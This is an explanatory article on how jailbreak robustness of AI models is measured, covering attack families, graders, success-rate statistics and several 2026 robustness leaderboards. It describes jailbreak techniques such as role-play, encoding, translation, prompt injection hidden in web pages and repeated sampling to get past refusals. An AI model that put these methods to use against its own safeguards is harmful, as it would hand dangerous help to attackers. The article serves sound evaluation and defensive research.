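# What a few attack types can show about which AI model best resists jailbreaks

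## Jailbreaks, attack families and success rates

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime or a weapon, and a jailbreak tries to get around that training by changing how the request reaches the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly defines it as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The attacker is a user of the system, who types in a prompt and reads the response.

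Jailbreaks work more often on some models than on others. To measure the difference, testers send the same attacks to several models and count the successes. Some organisations publish the results as a ranking, with the lowest success rate at the top. Such a ranking may not show which model best resists jailbreaks, though people read it that way. The tester has usually tried only a few types of attack on a limited list of requests, and a person or an automated grader had to decide which responses counted as successes.

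### The parts of a test

A jailbreak test starts with a list of requests. A request is the harmful goal, stated plainly; papers also call it a seed prompt, a base prompt or a goal. An attack is a way of presenting that request to the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, keeps the two strictly separate because an attack can be used with requests about every kind of harm, and the same request can be presented through many attacks. A model's results therefore form a grid, with attacks along one side and requests along the other.

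An attack family is a group of attacks that share a mechanism. Common families include role-play and fiction, which put the request inside a story or a persona; persuasion, which adds reasons to comply; encoding, which changes how the text is written; translation into a less common language; and automated search, in which a program searches for text that makes the model comply.

There is no agreed list of jailbreak families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven. Maple and colleagues use four families, divided into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms. NIST groups many hand-made attacks by the weakness they exploit. In its grouping, role-play exploits the conflict between the model's readiness to follow instructions and its safety training, while encoding and translation produce text that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover.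 Saying "we tested five attack families" is therefore not very informative unless the tester also says which scheme they used.

Testers also have to choose which variants to use within each family. A variant is one fully specified attack, such as one of the countless role-play prompts somebody could write. Maple and colleagues tried several configurations of each attack on three models and kept the ones with the highest success rates. This is a reasonable way to get strong attacks, but it means the chosen variants are not typical of their families. An attempt is one variant combined with one request and sent once to one model.

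The choice of attack families matters because their success rates differ widely. Averaged over the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, role-play and template attacks produced harmful responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding attacks and several other kinds each did so between 12.0 and 14.9% of the time. A tester who used mostly role-play would therefore report much higher rates for the same models than one who used mostly encoding. Maple and colleagues think the low rate for encoding could partly be due to models responding harmlessly because they cannot decode the disguised request, rather than because they refuse it.

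### Who decides what counts as a success

After each attempt, a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the attack succeeded. Studies define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, while others require a real effort to answer or a response that achieves the harmful goal. Maple and colleagues' judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harm as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a success.

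The grading method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each, and graded the results in three ways. One judge only looked for stock refusal phrases. Under this judge, translation attacks succeeded on 144 of 150 combinations of request and model (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. A second judge, a language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing, passed only 4 of the 150 (2.7%), the lowest rate. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help. They do not claim that their differences are statistically significant, and some details of which responses each judge received are unclear, but those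 details are unlikely to explain a gap of 93 percentage points.

### From attempts to a ranking

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, but papers differ in what they count as a try. Maple and colleagues divide by the number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the number of requests, and count a request as a success if any response to it passes the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because many papers report the share of goals met rather than the share of attacks that worked. The per-request rate rises as the tester makes more attempts at each request, so neither kind of rate is a good estimate of the other.

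An attack's success rate also includes some harmful responses that the model would have given without the attack. The models that Maple and colleagues tested gave harmful responses to 11.08% of requests without a jailbreak and 18.65% of requests with one.

Suppose a tester has six models, A to F, and five attack families, with one variant from each. The tester writes 100 requests and sends each to every model once using each variant. That makes 500 attempts per model, and the attack success rate is the share of these that the judge counts as successful.

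| Model | Successes in 500 attempts | Attack success rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12% | 1 |
| B | 70 | 14% | 2 |
| C | 90 | 18% | 3 |
| D | 95 | 19% | 4 |
| E | 125 | 25% | 5 |
| F | 200 | 40% | 6 |

Each family contributes 100 attempts, so a model's overall rate equals the average of its five family rates. That average doesn't show how the successes are spread across families. A total of 60 successes could be 12 in each family, or 60 in one family and none in the other four.

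Anyone choosing a model from this table will want to know whether A is the most robust of the six, whether A is really better than C, and whether the whole ranking is reliable.

### Sampling error, standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

The tester used 100 requests because nobody can try every harmful request. A different 100 of the same sort might have given A a rate of 11% or 14%. Britain's official statistics office, the ONS, defines sampling error as the gap between an estimate and the true value that arises only because the estimate is based on a sample. It defines non-sampling errors as those that would remain even if a survey reached the entire population. A judge that misreads responses causes non-sampling errors, and adding requests does not remove them.

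The standard error estimates the typical size of a test's sampling error, which can't be observed directly because the true value is unknown. For a rate p from n separate attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A, that is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

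A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which for A gives 9.2 to 14.8%. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 19 in 20 of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% describes this long run of intervals and not any single one. It therefore doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 9.2 and 14.8%, although the ONS guide includes this interpretation right after the correct one. A safer reading, also from the 2016 paper, is that the interval contains the possible true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

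Comparing two models requires the confidence interval around the difference between them. HSE's *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*, a methods note from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the usual rule that the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A and C are 6 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.4 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

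The p-value is the probability that a test would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two models had the same true rate and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. For A and C it is about 0.008, so under those conditions a gap of 6 points or more would appear in roughly 8 tests out of 1,000. For A and B, which are 2 points apart, it is about 0.35, and the interval for the difference runs from 2.2 points in B's favour to 6.2 in A's.

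Neither number is the probability that the two models are equally robust. The p-value is calculated by assuming they are, so it cannot also measure how likely that is. Nor does the 0.35 show that A and B are equal, since the data fit a real 4-point advantage for A just as well. These mistakes are common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found misreadings of both p-values and confidence intervals in every group.

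For jailbreak tests, the clause about "every other assumption" is probably the most important part of the definition. Greenland and colleagues explain that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions together and does not identify which one failed. The calculation for A and C treated the 500 attempts as separate draws, although the tester used the same 100 requests five times each. It also treated the two models' results as independent, although both models faced the same requests, and it took the five families as given and the judge as correct. The figure of 0.008 is only as reliable as these assumptions, and some of them are plainly false.

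### Three claims that people take from a ranking

In this test, attacks succeeded 60 times against A and 90 times against C. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a descriptive claim and compare it with the result of a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of the trial's patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. Expecting the same of other patients is an inferential claim, which depends on how the trial's patients relate to the others. Calling the new treatment better is an evaluative claim, which also requires survival to be the right thing to measure, even when side effects and cost are considered. "A is more robust than C" is both inferential and evaluative. It covers requests and attacks that the tester never tried, and it holds only if this success rate is a good measure of robustness.

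These claims also differ in how many models they involve. The smallest claim is that one model beats another, say that A beats C. Supporting it requires an estimate of the difference between the two and an accurate statement of that estimate's uncertainty. If whoever makes the claim chose the pair before seeing any results, the other models in the table don't matter.

The claim that A is the most robust of the six needs more evidence. A's true rate must be lower than each of the other five, so the claim can fail because of B even if A convincingly beats C, D, E and F. A was also singled out only after the results showed it had the lowest observed rate, and the model with the lowest observed rate is quite likely to have had some luck. The claim does not, however, require ranking the other five.

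The claim that the whole order is right is the hardest to support, because the models' true rates must match that order for all 15 pairs. The observed gaps between neighbours, from the top down, are 2, 4, 1, 6 and 15 points. The 15-point gap makes it very likely that F belongs below E, at least for these attacks. But C is ahead of D by only one point, or 5 attempts out of 500, and a different set of requests could easily reverse them. The whole order would then be wrong, although A could still be the most robust model and F the least.

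## What three public robustness rankings of 2026 are built on

The public rankings of 2026 are far larger than the invented test of models A to F, and their publishers designed them quite differently. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran a fixed set of attacks on leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers many more models and uses attacks from public contests. Gray Swan launched it on 1 December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index the same day with the article *Toward a safer future* (2026).

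| Ranking | Models | Source of the attacks | What decides a model's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | 4 | 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques | How many combinations work reliably, and what it costs to find one |
| Misuse benchmarks (Gray Swan) | 54 | Earlier public contests | Chance of a success within one attempt |
| November 2026 contest (Gray Swan) | 24 | The contestants | Successes per attempt |
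| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | 56 | Common techniques, in one of five evaluations | Refusals of harmful requests, combined with answers to harmless ones |

### Where the attacks come from

FAR.AI's 67 techniques are of four kinds. Twenty-three are core strategies, such as fictional settings, which carry the request and can work as an attack alone. Another 21 add something to a core strategy, such as a persona or an appeal to authority. Seventeen transform the text, for example by encoding or translating it, and 6 are follow-up messages for use after the model's first response. Many of the 67 are not attacks on their own, so the figure is not comparable with the four families or 17 mechanisms in the MLCommons benchmark.

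Most of the techniques came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm and colleagues adapted them instead of copying them word for word, since companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. Each variant combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. Even excluding combinations that make no sense, this allows more than 10⁸ variants.

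FAR.AI tested 1,500 of the combinations. It drew 1,000 at random, about 43 for each core strategy, which makes it possible to generalise to the other combinations but not to techniques outside the 67. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. The red-teamer also had to spread them evenly across the core strategies, but was free to choose additions and transformations that tend to work in practice, and did not tailor the variants to any particular model.

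The researchers left out adaptive attacks, in which a program sends a prompt, examines the response, changes the prompt and tries again, often many times. Running that loop for every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission probably matters most for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

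Gray Swan's contests do let attackers adapt, since contestants can read each response before writing the next message. The company has run 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants do not know which model they are attacking. Not all of these conversations were jailbreak attempts in the sense used here. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one contest about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post for an AI agent to find.

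The contests also supply attacks for Gray Swan's two misuse benchmarks, one on chemical weapons and one on biological weapons. Both include single messages and longer conversations. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from examining how varied the attacks are.

Jailbreaks have a smaller role in the Safety Index. Four of its five evaluations are adaptations of public ones, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether refusals hold up under "common adversarial techniques". It plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

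### From responses to scores

FAR.AI wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half state a harmful aim. A language model judges each response, scoring from 0 to 1 how fully it complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as a success if the response scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Compared with human graders, this judge misses real successes much more often than it reports false ones. FAR.AI did not test whether the harmful answers were accurate.

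Trying every variant with every request would have meant 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI instead screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Every variant carried 8 requests from the domain. It went on to the next stage if at least 4 succeeded.
2. The remaining variants carried 24 new requests, and needed at least 12 successes.
3. Those still left carried all 72 requests, including the 32 from the earlier stages, and needed at least 54 successes, or 75%.

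The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, and an effective variant could occasionally fail it by chance. Timm and colleagues call a variant that passes the third stage in at least one domain a universal jailbreak, and their leaderboard counts these rather than successful attempts. A variant that works on 70% of a domain's requests adds nothing to the count, while one that works on 75% adds as much as one that works every time. A model could therefore give a fair number of harmful responses and still have a count of zero.

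In the contests, Gray Swan counts every message from a user as an attempt and every success as a break. If a contestant gets a harmful answer on the 50th message, that is one break in 50 attempts, or 2%. A low rate can therefore mean that a model takes many messages to break, even if contestants who keep trying usually succeed. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

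The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis gives refusals of harmful requests more weight because the harms are serious. Even so, a model can move up the index by answering more harmless requests, even if its resistance to jailbreaks doesn't change.

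### What FAR.AI found

The leaderboard's four models fell into two groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI gives 95% confidence intervals for these counts, using the Wilson method, which suits rates close to zero. For the random variants, the intervals are roughly 50 to 80 per 1,000 for Grok and 11 to 28 for Gemini. They account for chance in which variants FAR.AI drew, but not for the choice of requests or techniques, or for mistakes by the judge. They are also harder to interpret for the expert's variants, because those were not drawn at random.

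The expert's choices made a large difference. About 2% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks against Gemini, compared with 46% of the expert's. For Grok, the figures were 6% and 77%. But both sets of variants showed much the same pattern of weaknesses. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two models and five domains by average success rate, and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the random and expert results, where 1 would mean identical orders. Some agreement was to be expected, because both sets used the same 67 techniques.

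Few of the successful jailbreaks can have involved requests that the models would have answered anyway. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted the model as complying if any of the ten responses was harmful. Grok complied with 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models, so they don't split into two groups in that domain. Companies seem to guard biology most heavily. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, all four companies' systems blocked most of them before the model produced anything.

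FAR.AI also compared three earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Among the expert's variants, it found 10 in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. But random search found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.3.

### What the cost estimates mean

Each cost in the table is the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also gives a figure of $24 for Grok's weakest domain.

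The full report has a second estimate, for an attacker who tries random variants one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. It also treats ten near-copies of one jailbreak as a smaller weakness than ten different ones. By this method, jailbreaking Grok costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found a jailbreak, and jailbreaking Gemini costs $307 to $581. The dollar amounts depend on the method, but the order of the models was the same under both methods and when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation.

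FAR.AI's search found no successful jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no average cost per success to report. FAR.AI instead gives both models a lower limit of about $14,200 per domain, based on the success rates that zero successes can rule out. The announcement's claim that costs differ "over a hundredfold" compares this limit with the estimates for the other two models. The limit is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The limit is therefore safer to treat as a rough common floor than as an estimate for a particular model.

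That price is also a reason to be cautious about measuring robustness by cost. If two models were equally easy to jailbreak, the one whose company charged more would look more secure. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker with its own tools and are useful to anyone else only for comparison.

### Why millions of attempts are not millions of observations

On the Gray Swan benchmarks, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, while Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. In the contest held from 16 to 27 November, rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's home page shows these rates without confidence intervals.

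Alongside the results of the November contest, Gray Swan lists 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. These totals cover 26 models and the contest ranking has 24, so they may not describe exactly the same thing. If all 5.7 million attempts were independent, the standard error of the 2.8% would be less than 0.01 percentage points, which might make intervals seem unimportant.

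The attempts are not independent, because each person made many of them. A skilled contestant succeeds more often than a beginner, and someone who finds an approach that works can reuse it on other requests and models. Each message in a conversation also depends on what came before it. Contestants can learn from one another too, through the contests' online chat community, which Kahn reports has about 15,000 members.

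The successes were spread unevenly. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants achieved a break, and they averaged 133 each. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet about three quarters of the contestants had none. Many of them may have given up after a few messages, or they may have been much less skilled. In either case, all the evidence about which attacks work comes from about a quarter of the contestants.

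Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. If n attempts come from people who each make m of them, it is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results of one person's attempts are, from 0 for no more similar than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Here m averages about 1,264. Gray Swan's totals do not reveal ρ, but even a small value has a large effect. If ρ were 0.01, the 5.7 million attempts would be worth about 420,000 independent ones. At 0.05 they would be worth about 89,000, and at 1 only 4,508, the number of people. The formula assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts. When a few people make most of them, the effective number is smaller still.

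Even 89,000 observations would be plenty for an overall rate, and a gap as wide as 0.3% to 11.4% is unlikely to be an accident of who took part. The order of models with similar rates is less certain, because each model has only a fraction of the attempts, and a few very good contestants who happened to concentrate on one model could raise its rate noticeably. Adding more people would help with this far more than collecting more messages from the same people. But they may be hard to find, since Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models.

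### Models and the filters around them

An AI company can place filters around a model to block requests before they reach the model or responses before they reach the user. FAR.AI attacked the models through the companies' own paid services, with these filters in place. When it sent its requests to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model answered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that OpenAI's system blocked ranged from none to all, depending on the domain and type of request. The zeros for these two models therefore describe the whole service, and may depend on its filters as much as on the model's training.

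Fredrikson told Kahn that every model in the public contests also has safeguards around it. Artificial Analysis tests companies' closed models through their own services too, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters, to copy what a motivated attacker could do. Its index therefore ranks filtered services and unfiltered models together.

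FAR.AI tested its four models under nearly the same conditions, though its announcement called them "identical". It tested Gemini two weeks before the others. It also ran the first screening stage at a medium level of reasoning for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and at a high level for Gemini and Grok. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT, the two models that held out, at a disadvantage.

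### What the publishers claim

FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard. It considers a model that fails to lack safeguards other companies already use, but it doesn't treat passing as proof that a model is secure. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, likewise said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI's summary makes a stronger claim by calling the attacks a "representative sample" of jailbreaks, but the report itself describes the 67 techniques as a working set that is not exhaustive.

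Gray Swan describes its tracker as a public record of how models behave on safety tests and says it publishes every result. It also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Kahn, it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October contest.

Artificial Analysis wants its index to help people choose a suitable model, but calls the current version "just a starting point". It limited the harmful requests to things that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

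## What quantity a ranking puts in order

Two testers can correctly rank the same models in different orders because "robustness" can refer to several quantities. Suppose that model A from the invented test gives harmful responses to 1% of requests without a jailbreak and 12% with one, while model C gives them to 10% and 18%. A has the lower rate in both cases. But MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, which introduced an early version of its benchmark, uses as its key metric the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety with and without jailbreaks. C ranks ahead of A on that metric because its gap is 8 percentage points and A's is 11.

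### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is the target quantity. Three choices define it:

- The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful.
- The distribution of requests determines which harmful goals matter, and how much weight each one gets.
- The attack conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

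The tester also needs a rule for turning several attempts at a request into one result.

In practice, a tester substitutes a judge for the success criterion and a list of 100 requests for every harmful request of that sort. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates. The target quantities must be worth comparing, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its target. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

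Chouldechova and colleagues found that a large 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, run by other researchers, failed the second condition. The comparison used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage rules, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against OpenAI's policy and concluded that answering one would clearly break it and answering two others clearly would not. They judged the other seven borderline, often because the request asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. The comparison reported a success rate above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, but that rate is weak evidence of how often those models broke the rules.

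Changing the attack conditions can also change a ranking. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models acting as agents, with attacks placed either in the data an agent reads or in the schema that describes its tools. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order between the two conditions, compared with about half expected for two unrelated rankings. These attacks target agents that use tools, so the figure may not apply to chatbot jailbreaks.

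Most success criteria count every success equally, though some jailbreaks are far more dangerous than others. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. Anthropic has published a similar draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels, each meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Severity on this scale can change over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Weighting by severity could rank a model with many trivial failures above one with a single grave failure.

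### One attempt or many

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

This is the any-of-K success rate. With p = 0.01, it is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

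A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, gave one a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first attack produced 392 responses per request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising one. The second attack produced only one response. An attack that works on 1% of attempts can therefore look much better than one that works on 31%, if it gets 392 attempts and the other gets one.

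Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the 2024 comparison to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88%, with a similar number of attempts but a different judge, and most of the others were below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model at an ordinary randomness setting. None of their 50 requests succeeded with one response each. With 100 responses each, half succeeded according to their stricter judge, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. Current models behind filters may resist repetition much better, but the formula applies to any model that sometimes fails.

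Two models with the same one-attempt rate can have very different any-of-K rates, because the chance of success varies between requests. In an extreme case, one model has a 10% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, while another always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. Both have a one-attempt rate of 10%, but after 50 attempts at each request, the first model has complied at least once with 99.5% of the requests and the second with 10%.

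Real models probably fall between these extremes. The next table uses three invented models, X, Y and Z. For each model, a jailbreak attempt's chance of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β and an average of α/(α + β). For a randomly chosen request, the probability that K attempts all fail is the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to K − 1. For X, this simplifies to 9/(9 + K), or 15% when K is 50.

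| Model | α | β | 1 attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 10% | 53% | 85% |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 26% | 37% |
| Z | 0.15 | 0.85 | 15% | 37% | 50% |

X and Y tie on one attempt, but after 50 attempts X has failed on more than twice as many requests as Y. This is because about 62% of requests have less than a 1% chance of succeeding against Y, compared with about 9% for X. Z looks worse than X on one attempt but much better after 50.

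Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's responses. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the any-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance on each attempt can add up to a large chance of at least one success in 49.

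This matters for Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks, which report the "chance of a break within one attempt". If attempts are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4% for chemical misuse is compatible with anywhere from a 1.4% to a 51% chance of at least one break in 50 attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon, whose one-attempt rate is 5.7%, the range is 5.7% to 95%. These ranges overlap too much for the one-attempt rates to show which model would better resist 50 attempts, although without other information GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to.

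One published reversal of this kind is between two attacks instead of two models. Nguyen and colleagues tried both attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. A rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request succeeded on 64% of requests, and a fictional-scenario attack with one response succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The results do not show models changing places, and attacks had the highest overall success rate on Vicuna, of the three models, under every judge.

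### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making a thousand attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p separately for each request and putting it into the formula, can miss requests that rarely succeed. A request with a true chance of 1 in 500 might never succeed in 100 attempts. Its estimated p would then be zero, and the formula would give it no chance of succeeding in any number of attempts.

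Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by fitting one beta distribution to all the requests together. Requests with no successes then get a small estimated chance of success, based on the results for the others. Their preferred method multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to predict the share still unbroken after N. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%. A small α means that the share of unbroken requests falls slowly as attempts increase.

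They tested the method on 159 requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 75.2%, and the method predicted 74.3% while the obvious one predicted 63.4%. They also found that two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini had switched order by the 15th attempt.

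This is good evidence that testers can predict the effect of ten times as many attempts if the attacker keeps repeating the same kind of attack. The fitted α describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so it cannot serve as a general score for the model. The method also needs some successful attacks, which testers may not have for the most robust models. Any-of-K rates bunch together when K is large. Ten of the twelve success rates that Feng and colleagues measured at 1,000 attempts were above 87%, which makes it hard to tell models apart.

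With only a few runs, it is safer not to extrapolate. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each task four times and estimates the any-of-2 rate by averaging over every pair of runs. If an attack worked in one run out of four, three of the six pairs include that run, so the estimate is 50%. The method cannot estimate rates for more than four attempts, and no successes in four runs is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works half the time would fail all four times in 1 case out of 16.

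The calculations in this part also depend on what the attacker changes between attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, distinguishes near-copies of one prompt, independently drawn variations and attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because success grows differently with the number of attempts for each. Near-copies tend to fail together, so trying 50 of them may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. The survey therefore treats a curve of success against attempts as a description of the attack and the judge as well as the model. It also advises against combining one-attempt, many-attempt and multi-message results into a single robustness curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

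### Success that has to be repeatable

Some testers count only repeatable successes, which are harder to achieve. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak only if all K verdicts on it are "harmful". If each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being "harmful" and K is 10, a jailbreak counts only 35% of the time.

In tests of four attacks on five open models, requiring ten verdicts from the judge instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Removing the randomness from the judge eliminated the drop, so the judge's inconsistency caused it. Rerunning the same attack with a different random seed also changed most success rates by up to 20 points, and some by as much as 50. Part of that spread comes from the test set, which has only 10 requests, so one changed result moves the rate by 10 points.

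The order of the attacks stayed the same when Monteuuis and colleagues required more verdicts. This suggests that rankings can be more stable than the rates behind them, as long as every entry uses the same rule. Rates from two papers may differ by 20 points only because the papers use different rules.

FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks also measures repeatability, but across requests. An attacker who needs one harmful answer should care about the any-of-K rate, while one who wants a reliable tool for many requests should care more about FAR.AI's count. The headline figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is the cost of finding such a tool.

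### The average attack or the strongest one

In the invented test, attacks from the five families succeed an average of 12% of the time against A and 18% against C. But the most effective family against A succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the most effective family against C. A is therefore more robust on average but less robust than C against the strongest attack tested on each. With 100 attempts per family, the 4-point gap between the maximums is too small to be reliable, but A certainly no longer has a large lead by this measure.

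The average across the five families describes an attacker who picks a family at random. Few people who have read about jailbreaks would do that, since anyone who knows which family works best against A can use it every time.

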